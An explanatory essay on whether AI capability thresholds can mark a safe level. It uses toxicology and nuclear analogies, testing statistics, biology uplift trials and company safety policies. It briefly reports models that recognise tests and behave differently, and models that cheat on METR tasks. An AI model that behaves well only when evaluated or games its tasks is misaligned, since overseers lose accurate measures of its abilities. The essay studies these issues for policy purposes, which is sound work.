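The best argument for a safe level of AI capability resembles the one for a safe level of chloroform. Some harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, require a person to complete several difficult steps, and failure at any one of them ends the attempt. A model that helps only a little with each step seems unlikely to enable anyone to complete them all.

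Suppose there are five steps, the attacker has one try at each, and each succeeds with probability q regardless of the others. Then

chance of completing the attack = q × q × q × q × q = q<sup>5</sup>

| Chance of success at each step (q) | Chance of completing all five | Successes expected in 10 attempts | Successes expected in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.032% | 0.003 | 32 |
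| 0.3 | 0.24% | 0.02 | 243 |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 7,776 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 6 | 59,049 |

Doubling q from 0.3 to 0.6 makes success 32 times as likely. A regulator who set a threshold near 0.3 would catch nearly all of the rise, which is a good reason to concentrate on capable models. But the probability of success is above zero whenever q is. At q = 0.3, the expected number of successes is about one every 41 years with ten attempts a year, and 243 a year with 100,000 attempts a year.

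The curve is also less steep if attackers can try again. At q = 0.3, an attacker who gets three tries at each step has a 66 percent chance of passing it and a 12 percent chance of completing all five, about fifty times the chance with one try per step. Someone attacking a computer network can often retry with little loss, while someone working with pathogens loses time and materials with each failure and may attract attention. The argument from hard steps therefore applies better to biological attacks than to cyberattacks.

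The calculation also assumes that the model helps equally with every step. If it raises only one step from 0.3 to 0.6 and the other four stay at 0.3, the chance of completing the attack doubles to only about 0.5 percent. For an attacker with a 0.9 chance at each of the other four steps, the same help raises the chance from 20 to 39 percent. A limited model could therefore be very useful to an expert with one weakness even if it is nearly useless to a beginner.

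An attacker's chance of success would be exactly zero only if at least one step were impossible, much as the NRC's staff thought a radiation dose would be safe only if DNA repair were perfect. A model adds no harm only if it does not improve any attacker's chances at any step that matters. A chess program surely meets that condition, but a general-purpose model that explains technical papers and fixes broken code probably does not, even if it is well below the thresholds in company policies. So there probably is a no-effect threshold for AI, but it is lower than the thresholds developers use.

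### Harms that grow with volume

Many harms don't require a chain of hard steps. If a fraudster writes 100 messages a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of tricking somebody out of $1,000, the expected loss is $10 a day. A model that writes 10,000 equally persuasive messages a day raises the expected loss to $1,000 a day. The expected harm is proportional to the number of messages, as in the linear no-threshold model, but a test of the model's persuasive skill would show no uplift.

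The straight line can't continue forever, since spam filters improve and people learn to distrust strangers. Fraud also couldn't grow this way until models wrote fluently enough to produce convincing messages. But models passed that point years ago, and a threshold set at the frontier doesn't help against fraudulent messages that weaker models already write well.

In the first draft of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from November 2024, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) used capability to define intolerable risks from deliberate misuse. After two workshops and the publication of a draft EU Code of Practice, they added harms that build up across many uses, such as discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions. They now think the most probable of the less visible risks come from this kind of accumulation.

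Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that they never meant to regulate fraud. The company policies described earlier are about catastrophes, and consumer law already covers scams. This is a fair defence of the policies, but it doesn't show that models below the threshold are safe. Lawmakers who exempt weaker models from all duties on that assumption would miss the harms that depend on volume.

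### Attackers who are almost good enough

Toxicologists have a further argument against safe levels, which applies even to chemicals the body can resist. People already carry damage from age, diet and other exposures. A new chemical that acts through the same process adds to that damage, and in a large population somebody is always close to the point where the body can no longer cope. The population as a whole therefore has no threshold, even if each person has one. The NRC staff reasoned similarly when they argued against a safe radiation dose. They saw no reason why the body's defences would act differently on tumours caused by radiation and tumours that arise spontaneously.

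In AI, the counterpart of existing damage is existing skill. Suppose 10,000 people want to carry out an attack that requires 145 points of skill. Their skill follows a bell curve with an average of 100 points and a standard deviation of 15, so about 13 or 14 of them can already do it. Now suppose they all get a model that adds a fixed number of points to their skill.

| Points added by the model | Attackers able to succeed | Increase |
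|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | – |
| 0.5 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 38 | 25 |
| 15 | 228 | 214 |
| 30 | 1,587 | 1,573 |

The people who become able to succeed are those who were short by no more than the points added. For a small uplift,

extra capable attackers ≈ N × f(T) × u

where N is the number of would-be attackers, T is the skill the attack requires, f(T) is the share of attackers per point of skill at that level, and u is the uplift in points. Here that comes to about three extra attackers per point. Every attacker faces a sharp threshold at 145, but the total rises almost in a straight line from zero uplift. It steepens later, when the uplift starts to reach the much larger number of people nearer the average.

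An increase of this size would also be hard to notice. If about 13 attackers succeeded in a typical year, chance alone would change the number by three or four from year to year, as much as a one-point uplift would add. So the lack of recorded harm from weaker models is poor evidence that they are harmless, for much the same reason that cancer statistics can't show whether a tiny dose of radiation is safe.

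The argument depends on there being people just short of 145 points. Suppose instead that 50 specialists are well above the requirement, while the other 9,950 people are amateurs with no more than 110 points. An uplift of less than 35 points would then create no new attackers, so 35 would be a true no-effect threshold. Such a gap could exist for attacks that need years of training in a specialised laboratory, although graduate students, technicians and scientists in neighbouring fields probably fill part of it. The number of would-be attackers also matters. With 100 on the original bell curve instead of 10,000, a one-point uplift would add only 0.03 attackers on average, which a regulator could reasonably accept.

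A more serious objection is that a weak model may not help someone who is already nearly skilled enough, whereas adding the same number of points to everyone's skill assumes that it does. If a model could only bring people up to its own level, a 120-point model would raise a 90-point attacker to 120 and do nothing for someone at 144. Nobody new would succeed until a model reached the required 145 points, when everyone with access to it could, so harm from AI would have a real and very sharp threshold.

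Which picture is more accurate depends on how people use the models. A single score doesn't show that people have different strengths. A biologist who scores 144 overall may be a poor programmer, and a model with little to add in biology could still write the code. Models can also save time for people who already know how to do every step. For general-purpose models, adding points is therefore probably the better approximation, though the real uplift would vary from person to person. Developers could check this by measuring uplift separately for beginners and for people close to success, because the argument depends on the second group and a study of beginners alone would miss them.

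### The case for thresholds without a safe level

If models below a threshold do add some harm, the threshold needs another justification and is harder to set. Raman and colleagues recommend a safety margin to allow for uncertainty, but EPA got its margin for chloroform by dividing a dose it took to be safe by 1,000. Without a safe level to divide, the regulator has to decide how much harm to tolerate and work back to a capability threshold.

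How much protection a safety margin gives depends on how the harm occurs. If an attack requires five successful steps, halving the chance of success at each step cuts completed attacks by a factor of 32, whereas halving the number of fraudulent messages only halves the fraud. A regulator can therefore rely on a modest margin for some catastrophic attacks but would need a very large one for harms that grow with volume.

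The main practical argument for a capability threshold is that capability is easier to measure than risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that aviation regulators can draw on records of past failures, which AI regulators mostly lack. Raman and colleagues add that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range. If specialists put the yearly chance of a disaster somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, regulators can't tell whether a model meets a cap of 1 in 10,000 and so can be released. Testers can at least observe whether the model completes a given task.

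This argument assumes that tests bring out what a model can do and that more capable models are generally more dangerous. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and a less capable model can pose more risk than a more capable one simply because more people use it. Setting a capability threshold also still requires estimating risk. Someone who decides that a model must not be able to automate a network attack has already made a rough judgement of how likely harm becomes at that point. The threshold lets them make that judgement once, in advance, instead of for every model, which is useful if the judgement was good.

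Fixed thresholds are also predictable. A developer that knows which abilities will trigger extra duties can plan its safeguards and release dates. Under ALARA, by contrast, nuclear operators differed widely in how much they would spend to reduce doses, according to the NRC, because nobody could say when they had done enough. This advantage depends on precise wording, and terms like "severe" and "significant" do not offer much predictability. It also depends on the threshold staying in a sensible place as models, tools and users change.

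A fixed threshold is predictable, but it gives a developer just below it no regulatory reason to make its model any safer. This is the AI version of Lyman's objection. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, explains that British nuclear regulators deal with this problem by requiring operators to keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost disproportionately more than they are worth. An AI regulator could impose the same duty below a capability threshold, but this would bring back some of the uncertainty that the threshold was supposed to remove.

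Thresholds also limit the duties to a few developers, so regulators can examine those developers closely and small companies avoid the expense. This is reasonable only if the exempt models do little harm in total, not just individually. If 1,000 exempt models each add 1 percent as much harm as one regulated model, together they add ten times as much. The exemption is easier to defend when an attack involves hard steps, because with equal numbers of attempts per model, it would take 32 models at q = 0.3 to cause as many completed attacks as one at q = 0.6. For fraud, a widely used cheap model could easily do more damage than the most capable one.

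Finally, a threshold lets developers commit themselves before they have a finished model and customers waiting for it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some safeguards take a long time to prepare, and that decisions about safety may become ad hoc if thresholds aren't set beforehand. Setting them early helps only if developers have foreseen the right dangers and keep their commitments, and a company that can rewrite its own policy can remove a threshold as a model approaches it. A law would be harder to change, but it could set a cap on the probability of harm in advance just as well as a capability threshold. The threshold would still have an advantage, because a developer under commercial pressure can lower its estimate of a risk by changing a few debatable assumptions, but would find it harder to deny that a model had completed a task in front of independent testers.

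## Can testing show that a system is below a threshold?

Testers who see a model complete a dangerous task know that it can do the task, but they learn much less from seeing it fail. The model may be incapable of the task, or it may succeed once in fifty attempts, or only with better instructions or a tool the testers did not give it. A capability threshold usually lets the developer go ahead when testers find no capability above it, so its usefulness depends on how well testing can rule out such a capability.

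A test that finds no effect justifies concluding that there is none only if the test would very probably have revealed an effect that was there.

### How much a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose testers run a model n times and never see a harmful output. If every run has the same chance p of producing one, and the runs are independent, then

chance that all n runs are clean = (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

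The testers can't work out p from this, but they can ask how large p could be before their clean result would be a surprise. By convention, a surprise is something that would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate that the results still leave plausible at that level of confidence. For small p, (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> is very close to e<sup>−np</sup>, and e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and

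upper confidence bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a model that people use 10 million times a day.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible rate of harmful outputs | Harmful outputs a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but a thousand clean tests are only weak evidence of that. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the system would produce 10,000 harmful outputs a day, and testers would still have a 37 percent chance of seeing none in a thousand runs.

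Tests of ability usually involve far fewer runs, because each one takes longer. If a model fails ten times out of ten to break into a test network, its success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. (The rule of three gives 30 percent because it is less accurate for small samples.) A much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can run hundreds of copies of the model.

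The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of the same ten questions are closer to ten independent tests than to a thousand. Attackers keep whatever works and try variations on it, so their success rate can be well above the rate in a random sample. If a system fails on 0.3 percent of requests, even an unskilled person who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one harmful output.

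Researchers often leave out this kind of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on testing language models, cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. Only 16 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Why a smaller study gives a higher "safe" dose

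Toxicologists have had this problem for decades with the NOAEL, the highest tested dose at which a study found no significant harm. Their main criticism is that a NOAEL depends on the size of the study as well as on the chemical. Real harm is harder to distinguish from chance in a small group of animals, so smaller studies tend to miss it and produce a higher "safe" dose.

In an invented example, two laboratories give rats 1 or 5 milligrams of the same chemical per kilogram of body weight. Neither finds significant harm at 1 milligram. At 5 milligrams, both find liver damage in 30 percent of the rats, compared with 10 percent of untreated rats. The only difference is that one laboratory uses 10 rats per group and the other uses 50.

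| | 10 rats per group | 50 rats per group |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated rats with liver damage | 1 | 5 |
| Rats with liver damage at 5 mg | 3 | 15 |
| Is the difference statistically significant? | no | yes |
| NOAEL | 5 mg | 1 mg |
| Lower limit of the benchmark dose | 0.8 mg | 1.2 mg |

The difference between three damaged livers and one could easily be due to chance, so the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) in the small study is 5 milligrams. The large study finds the same rates of damage, but its NOAEL is 1 milligram. A regulator who divided the NOAEL by the usual safety factor of 100 would permit five times as much of the chemical using the small study as using the large one.

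The last row shows the alternative, which is to use a benchmark dose. Toxicologists first choose a small effect, often damage in 10 percent of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy. They fit a dose-response curve to the data and read off the dose that produces this effect. Then they calculate how low that dose could plausibly be, given the number of animals, and use the lower limit as the starting point for the permitted dose. In the example, a simple curve through the untreated and 5-milligram groups puts the benchmark dose at about 2.1 milligrams in both studies. The lower limit is 1.2 milligrams for the large study and 0.8 for the small one, so the laboratory that tested fewer animals now gets a stricter permitted dose.

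The method has its own weaknesses. Different curves can fit the same data and give different answers, especially at doses below those tested, and someone has to decide that 10 percent is the right effect to look for. But toxicologists don't have to claim that the dose is harmless. They choose an amount of harm and show, with stated confidence, that the dose causes no more than that. This is much closer to a probability-of-harm target than to a no-effect threshold.

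### A laboratory trial with novices

AI developers face a similar choice when they test for uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of AI uplift for novices in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

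The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. AI did not help people complete it. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that about 19 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Only 6.6 percent succeeded without AI. At that rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise to about 12 percent. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 700 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a rise.

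The researchers also combined results from all five tasks in the trial, the three core ones plus handling small volumes of liquid and measuring genetic material. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to well over a doubling, with an 86 percent probability that AI helped. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. But the AI group also did better on other measures. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

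### The same trial under different rules

Whether the models in this trial were below a threshold depends on who has to prove what.

| Rule | Question for the evaluator | Answer from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, and someone must show that the model crossed it | Did AI significantly increase completion? | No, so the model is below |
| Threshold at a doubling of success, and the developer must show that the model is below it | Do the data exclude a doubling? | No, so the developer has not shown it |
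| Threshold at a tripling of success, with the same burden of proof | Do the data exclude a tripling? | Yes, for a typical task |
| Probability-of-harm target | How much more likely does this make an attack? | The trial alone can't settle it |

The first reading treats the result like a NOAEL, and a smaller trial would have been even more likely to produce the result the developer wanted. The second and third readings work like a benchmark dose. The regulator names an amount of uplift that matters, and the developer has to show that the plausible range lies below it. Under this burden of proof, a larger trial helps a developer whose model is safe, because it narrows the range.

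For a probability-of-harm target, an evaluator would have to connect uplift in the laboratory to the chance of an attack, and the two need not rise by the same factor. Forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. If risk rises fairly smoothly between no uplift and fivefold uplift, the central estimate of 1.4-fold uplift would correspond to an outbreak risk 10 to 16 percent higher, and the upper end of the range, 2.62-fold, to a risk 40 to 50 percent higher. Under a rule that allowed a 25 percent increase, these models would therefore pass on the central estimate and fail on the upper end.

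These percentages depend on one forecast and a guess about what lies between two points, so no regulator should rely on them. They do show how a regulator with a probability-of-harm target could use an uncertain result that would change nothing under a capability threshold unless it crossed that threshold. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's authors, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several of them to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

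### What later studies add

The trial tested the models of mid-2025, and its results may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) analyses the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the models often gave wrong advice, including on computer-based work. The 2026 models it checked no longer made several of the important mistakes. Part of the missing uplift therefore came from the models' errors rather than from the difficulty of learning laboratory skills from text. The paper concludes that a new trial could find a larger effect, a prediction that a trial still needs to confirm.

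AI helped novices much more when the whole task was on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were about as old as those in the laboratory trial. If a developer set its threshold at a doubling of success, its system would be clearly above the threshold on the computer tasks, but the developer could not tell from the laboratory trial whether it was above or below. Laboratory work is closer to what an attacker would have to do, although the trial also left out some of the hardest parts, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

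Studies of attack planning have given mixed results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that an OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild uplift from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant, and that RAND researchers found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent, large study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. People with a little scientific education planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on paper, with or without a model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which had been made with one.

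Gupta and colleagues set out their criteria before looking for an effect. The attack had to be on a scale of at least 100 casualties, and the uplift had to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. They confirmed such uplift only for radiological attacks. But they also compared the model's instructions with an expert teacher's, and by that criterion the model sometimes reached expert level in the other fields too. Which fields were above the threshold therefore depended on the criterion. Stating the criteria in advance at least prevents a developer from picking the favourable one afterwards. It doesn't remove the problem with the NOAEL, because if uplift must be statistically significant, a small study can still miss an effect and the model will be classed as below the threshold.

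Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates that risk. The developer compared an early version of its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing model, by asking novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus. It acknowledges that the study was small and included no laboratory work, and that the result was not statistically significant. It used the result as only one input to its assessment. Even a large study would measure only how much more Beam helps novices than Kimi K3 does, not how much either model helps them compared with the internet alone.

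Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. As of early November 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. This is partly because such trials take a long time. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running, and that a team of four had worked on it for over a year. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using quicker tests in between. That plan works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, and a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) can't take them back.

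### What testers fail to bring out

All these studies measure what people got a model to do, which may be less than it can do. Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's full abilities capability elicitation. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices often failed to get the models' best performance. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Participants who uploaded more images were no more successful at growing cells, so this may not have mattered much. METR adds that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so an attacker a year after release may have better tools and more practice than anyone in the original test.

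Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

A test that fails to bring out a dangerous ability makes the model look safer than it is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, work out what this means for thresholds. They place all models on a single scale of danger and assume that tests can miss an ability but never report one that isn't there. The highest level at which a test succeeds is then a lower bound on how dangerous the model is. If tests are equally sensitive at every level,

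chance of missing that a model has crossed the threshold = e<sup>−k × d</sup>

where d is how far the model is past the threshold and k is the sensitivity of the tests per unit of danger. A model exactly at the threshold goes unnoticed every time. With k = 1, testers miss a model one unit past the threshold 37 percent of the time and a model three units past it 5 percent of the time.

The arithmetic is the same as in the rule of three. To be 95 percent sure of catching a crossing, k × d has to be about 3, where k is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far the model is past the threshold. Poor tests will therefore reliably catch only models that are well past it. A regulator could allow for this by setting the threshold 3 ÷ k below the level it fears, as a safety margin. Doubling the sensitivity would halve the margin. Nobody knows k for real tests, and real dangers do not fit on a single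 scale, but the calculation is still useful because it shows how progress in AI reduces the margin. If new models are three units more dangerous every year and testing does not improve, a margin of three units lasts a year.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's experience shows what can happen when it stays unclear for a long time whether a model is below a threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required the company to add defined safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, and implied that it would pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite.

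Anthropic (2026) reports that its capability levels proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic calls this condition a "zone of ambiguity".

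While a model was in this zone, Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It says these were affordable, but the next levels would have been much harder to implement. It cites a RAND report which found that the strongest standard for protecting a model from theft could not currently be met, and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also says that uncertain evidence made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act, at a time when American politics had turned against regulation.

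Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to keep its existing protections and to publish a report on the overall level of risk every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Version 3.0 drops the implied promise to pause. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 2026.

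*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, sets out objections to the policy and defences of it. They write that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking that promise would have brought heavy public criticism. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review only in narrow circumstances.

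Williams and Freund counter that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without similar protections, so the promise was weaker than many people believed. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision, but came to think it was better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain commitments it would not honor.

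Ambiguous test results do not fully justify the revision. If tests don't show which side of a threshold a model is on, a policy can specify what the developer must assume, and Anthropic had been doing this. The cautious assumption became hard to keep because of the cost of the next set of safeguards and the fear of falling behind less careful rivals. Those are serious reasons, but better tests would not remove them, because a clear result above the threshold would have brought the same expense and the same fear.

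The revision also changed what Anthropic has to show. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 sets a higher threshold for automated research, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. At that threshold, it only recommends that the industry provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, though Anthropic's risk reports may contain some of the same reasoning.

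### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI handled an unclear result differently in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the two cyber levels in its policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger security controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began a limited release with restrictions on the model's cyber abilities.

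If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, it would have added the extra controls more than three weeks later. Acting early caused some delay, and in this case the suspicion turned out to be right. For a model that can attack computer systems, the weeks before release matter too, because the developer's staff and software agents are already using it.

Still, "cannot rule out" needs a standard of proof. Taken literally, it applies to almost any capable model, since even after a million failed attempts at an attack, a success rate of 3 in a million remains plausible. A developer that acted on every such possibility could never release anything. Without a standard, a developer could also claim to have ruled out a danger after ten failed attempts. A workable rule would state the success rate that matters and the level of confidence required. For example, a developer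 might have to show with 95 percent confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts at a particular attack, which would take about 300 failed attempts in a row.

More attempts do not help when testers disagree about what counts as success. For example, METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. METR did not consider the figures robust.

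If a regulator had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, the same model would be well below it under one scoring method and well above it under the other two. Running more tasks would make each estimate more precise but would not bring the three closer together.

How testers should score cheating depends on the danger the threshold covers. If the threshold concerns a model's ability to do honest research, a model that finds the answer key has not shown that ability, so a failing score makes sense. If it concerns cyberattacks, finding an unintended way into a system is a large part of the skill, and a tester who marks it as a failure could place a dangerous model below the threshold.

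## What would a probability-of-harm target say, and who would set it?

A regulator who limits the probability of harm does not have to decide which abilities are dangerous. But a figure such as "1 in a million" is meaningless until the regulator specifies the harm and the period it covers. Someone also has to choose the figure, and other industries have chosen very different ones.

### What a complete target specifies

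Koessler and colleagues found no good general guidance on how to write such a target, so they reviewed the ones used in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and the transport of hazardous materials. Based on their review, a complete target for AI-assisted cyberattacks might read: "There must be no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance that, within twelve months of this model's release, criminals anywhere in the world carry out a cyberattack that causes over $1 billion in damage and would not have happened without the model."

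| What the target specifies | In the example | What a different choice would do |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | damage from criminal cyberattacks | adding biological attacks would make more risks share the same limit |
| Size of harm | over $1 billion | a figure of $10 million would count many more attacks |
| Period | twelve months | over ten years, the same yearly risk would be about ten times as large |
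| Place | anywhere in the world | counting one country's losses would ignore attacks on all the others |
| Causation | the attack would not have happened without the model | counting indirect effects would bring in harms such as job losses |
| Total or marginal risk | the increase | a limit on total risk would include attacks that criminals would carry out anyway |

Some of these choices are awkward for AI. A period of twelve months fits the business year, but Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year target would exclude that risk. US nuclear regulators can measure risk to people within 1 mile or 50 miles of a plant, whereas an AI company's customers, and the people they might harm, may be anywhere.

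Causation is harder still. Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's action. Suppose ten companies each release a model that would enable a gang to carry out the same attack. If any one company had held its model back, the gang would have used another, so no single model made a difference. All ten companies would meet a limit on marginal risk, however strict, even though their models together made the attack possible. To avoid this result, a regulator would have to compare a world with all ten models to a world with none, then divide the added risk among the companies.

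The target should also specify whether it applies to the risk before safeguards or the risk that remains after them. Ziosi and colleagues call these inherent risk and residual risk. Residual risk is the sensible choice for a release decision, because the public will face the model with its safeguards in place.

### One in a billion per conversation

The period and the unit can change a risk from negligible to near certain. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast. A "40 percent chance of rain" may mean that it rains on 40 percent of such days, or that the chance of rain is 40 percent at any given moment, in which case it will almost certainly rain at some point that day.

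The AI Act's definition of risk leaves the same choice open between a single interaction and a year of them, and a few figures show how much depends on it. If each conversation with a system has a probability p of causing serious harm, and conversations are independent, then

chance of at least one serious harm in n conversations = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With p at one in a billion:

| Conversations | Chance of at least one serious harm |
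|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001% |
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 3.65 billion (10 million a day for a year) | 97% |

Aviation also sets a limit of one in a billion for the worst failures, measured per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. The AI system in the last row of the table would cause three to four serious harms every year. Copying aviation's number without its unit would therefore produce a much weaker rule.

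Gasiola and colleagues advise regulators to require estimates under several interpretations of probability, since none is right for every purpose. A developer could report the chance of harm per conversation, the chance per year, and the number of conversations it expects. The yearly figure would be more useful to a regulator assessing the burden on society, and the figure per conversation to a user assessing their own risk.

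### How other industries chose their numbers

Aviation's limit is part of a scale that requires worse failures to be rarer. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects limits from many industries, lists the US version. Failures that slightly increase the crew's workload may happen between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 flight-hours. Those that could injure or kill a few passengers must be rarer than once in 10 million flight-hours, and those that could kill many must be rarer than once in a billion.

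US nuclear regulators based their safety goals on risks that people already faced. A plant should add less than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' existing risk of dying from accidents or cancer. If a neighbour's chance of dying from cancer is 2 in 1,000 a year, for example, the plant should add less than 2 in a million. The regulators also compared nuclear power with coal, which they called "the competing form of generating electricity". Engineers work with limits derived from these goals. According to the post, these are 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large release of radiation. France's limits are ten times stricter for core damage and a hundred times stricter for a large release.

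A target defined as a percentage of background risk should change as that risk changes. According to the post, however, the absolute figures in use today come from 1980s American death rates, and nobody has updated them. A regulator who tied an AI target to the current rate of cyberattacks would have to decide whether the target should rise if attacks became more common.

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators choose a number by copying another industry, weighing costs against benefits, or looking at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. Most seem to have copied another industry, which may be why so many use the same limit on an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million per year.

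Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, which found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 10<sup>-6</sup> in Britain, for transporting dangerous substances, to 10<sup>-11</sup> in Switzerland, for fixed installations and tunnels. Part of this 100,000-fold difference may reflect the different activities, but it also shows that an AI regulator cannot get a single number by copying other industries.

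The Netherlands adds a deliberate aversion to large accidents. For a nuclear accident that kills 10 × N people,

highest acceptable probability per year = 10<sup>-5</sup> ÷ N<sup>2</sup>

The Dutch formula allows an accident that kills 10 people (N = 1) a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 a year, and one that kills 1,000 people (N = 100) a probability of up to 1 in a billion. The second accident is 100 times as deadly but must be 10,000 times as rare. A limit on expected deaths would require it to be only 100 times as rare, so the formula partly corrects for the way expected harm underweights extreme events.

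### The few numbers proposed for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed the best-known target. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes 1 in 10 million a year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and reasons that the acceptable chance of human extinction must be lower, between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

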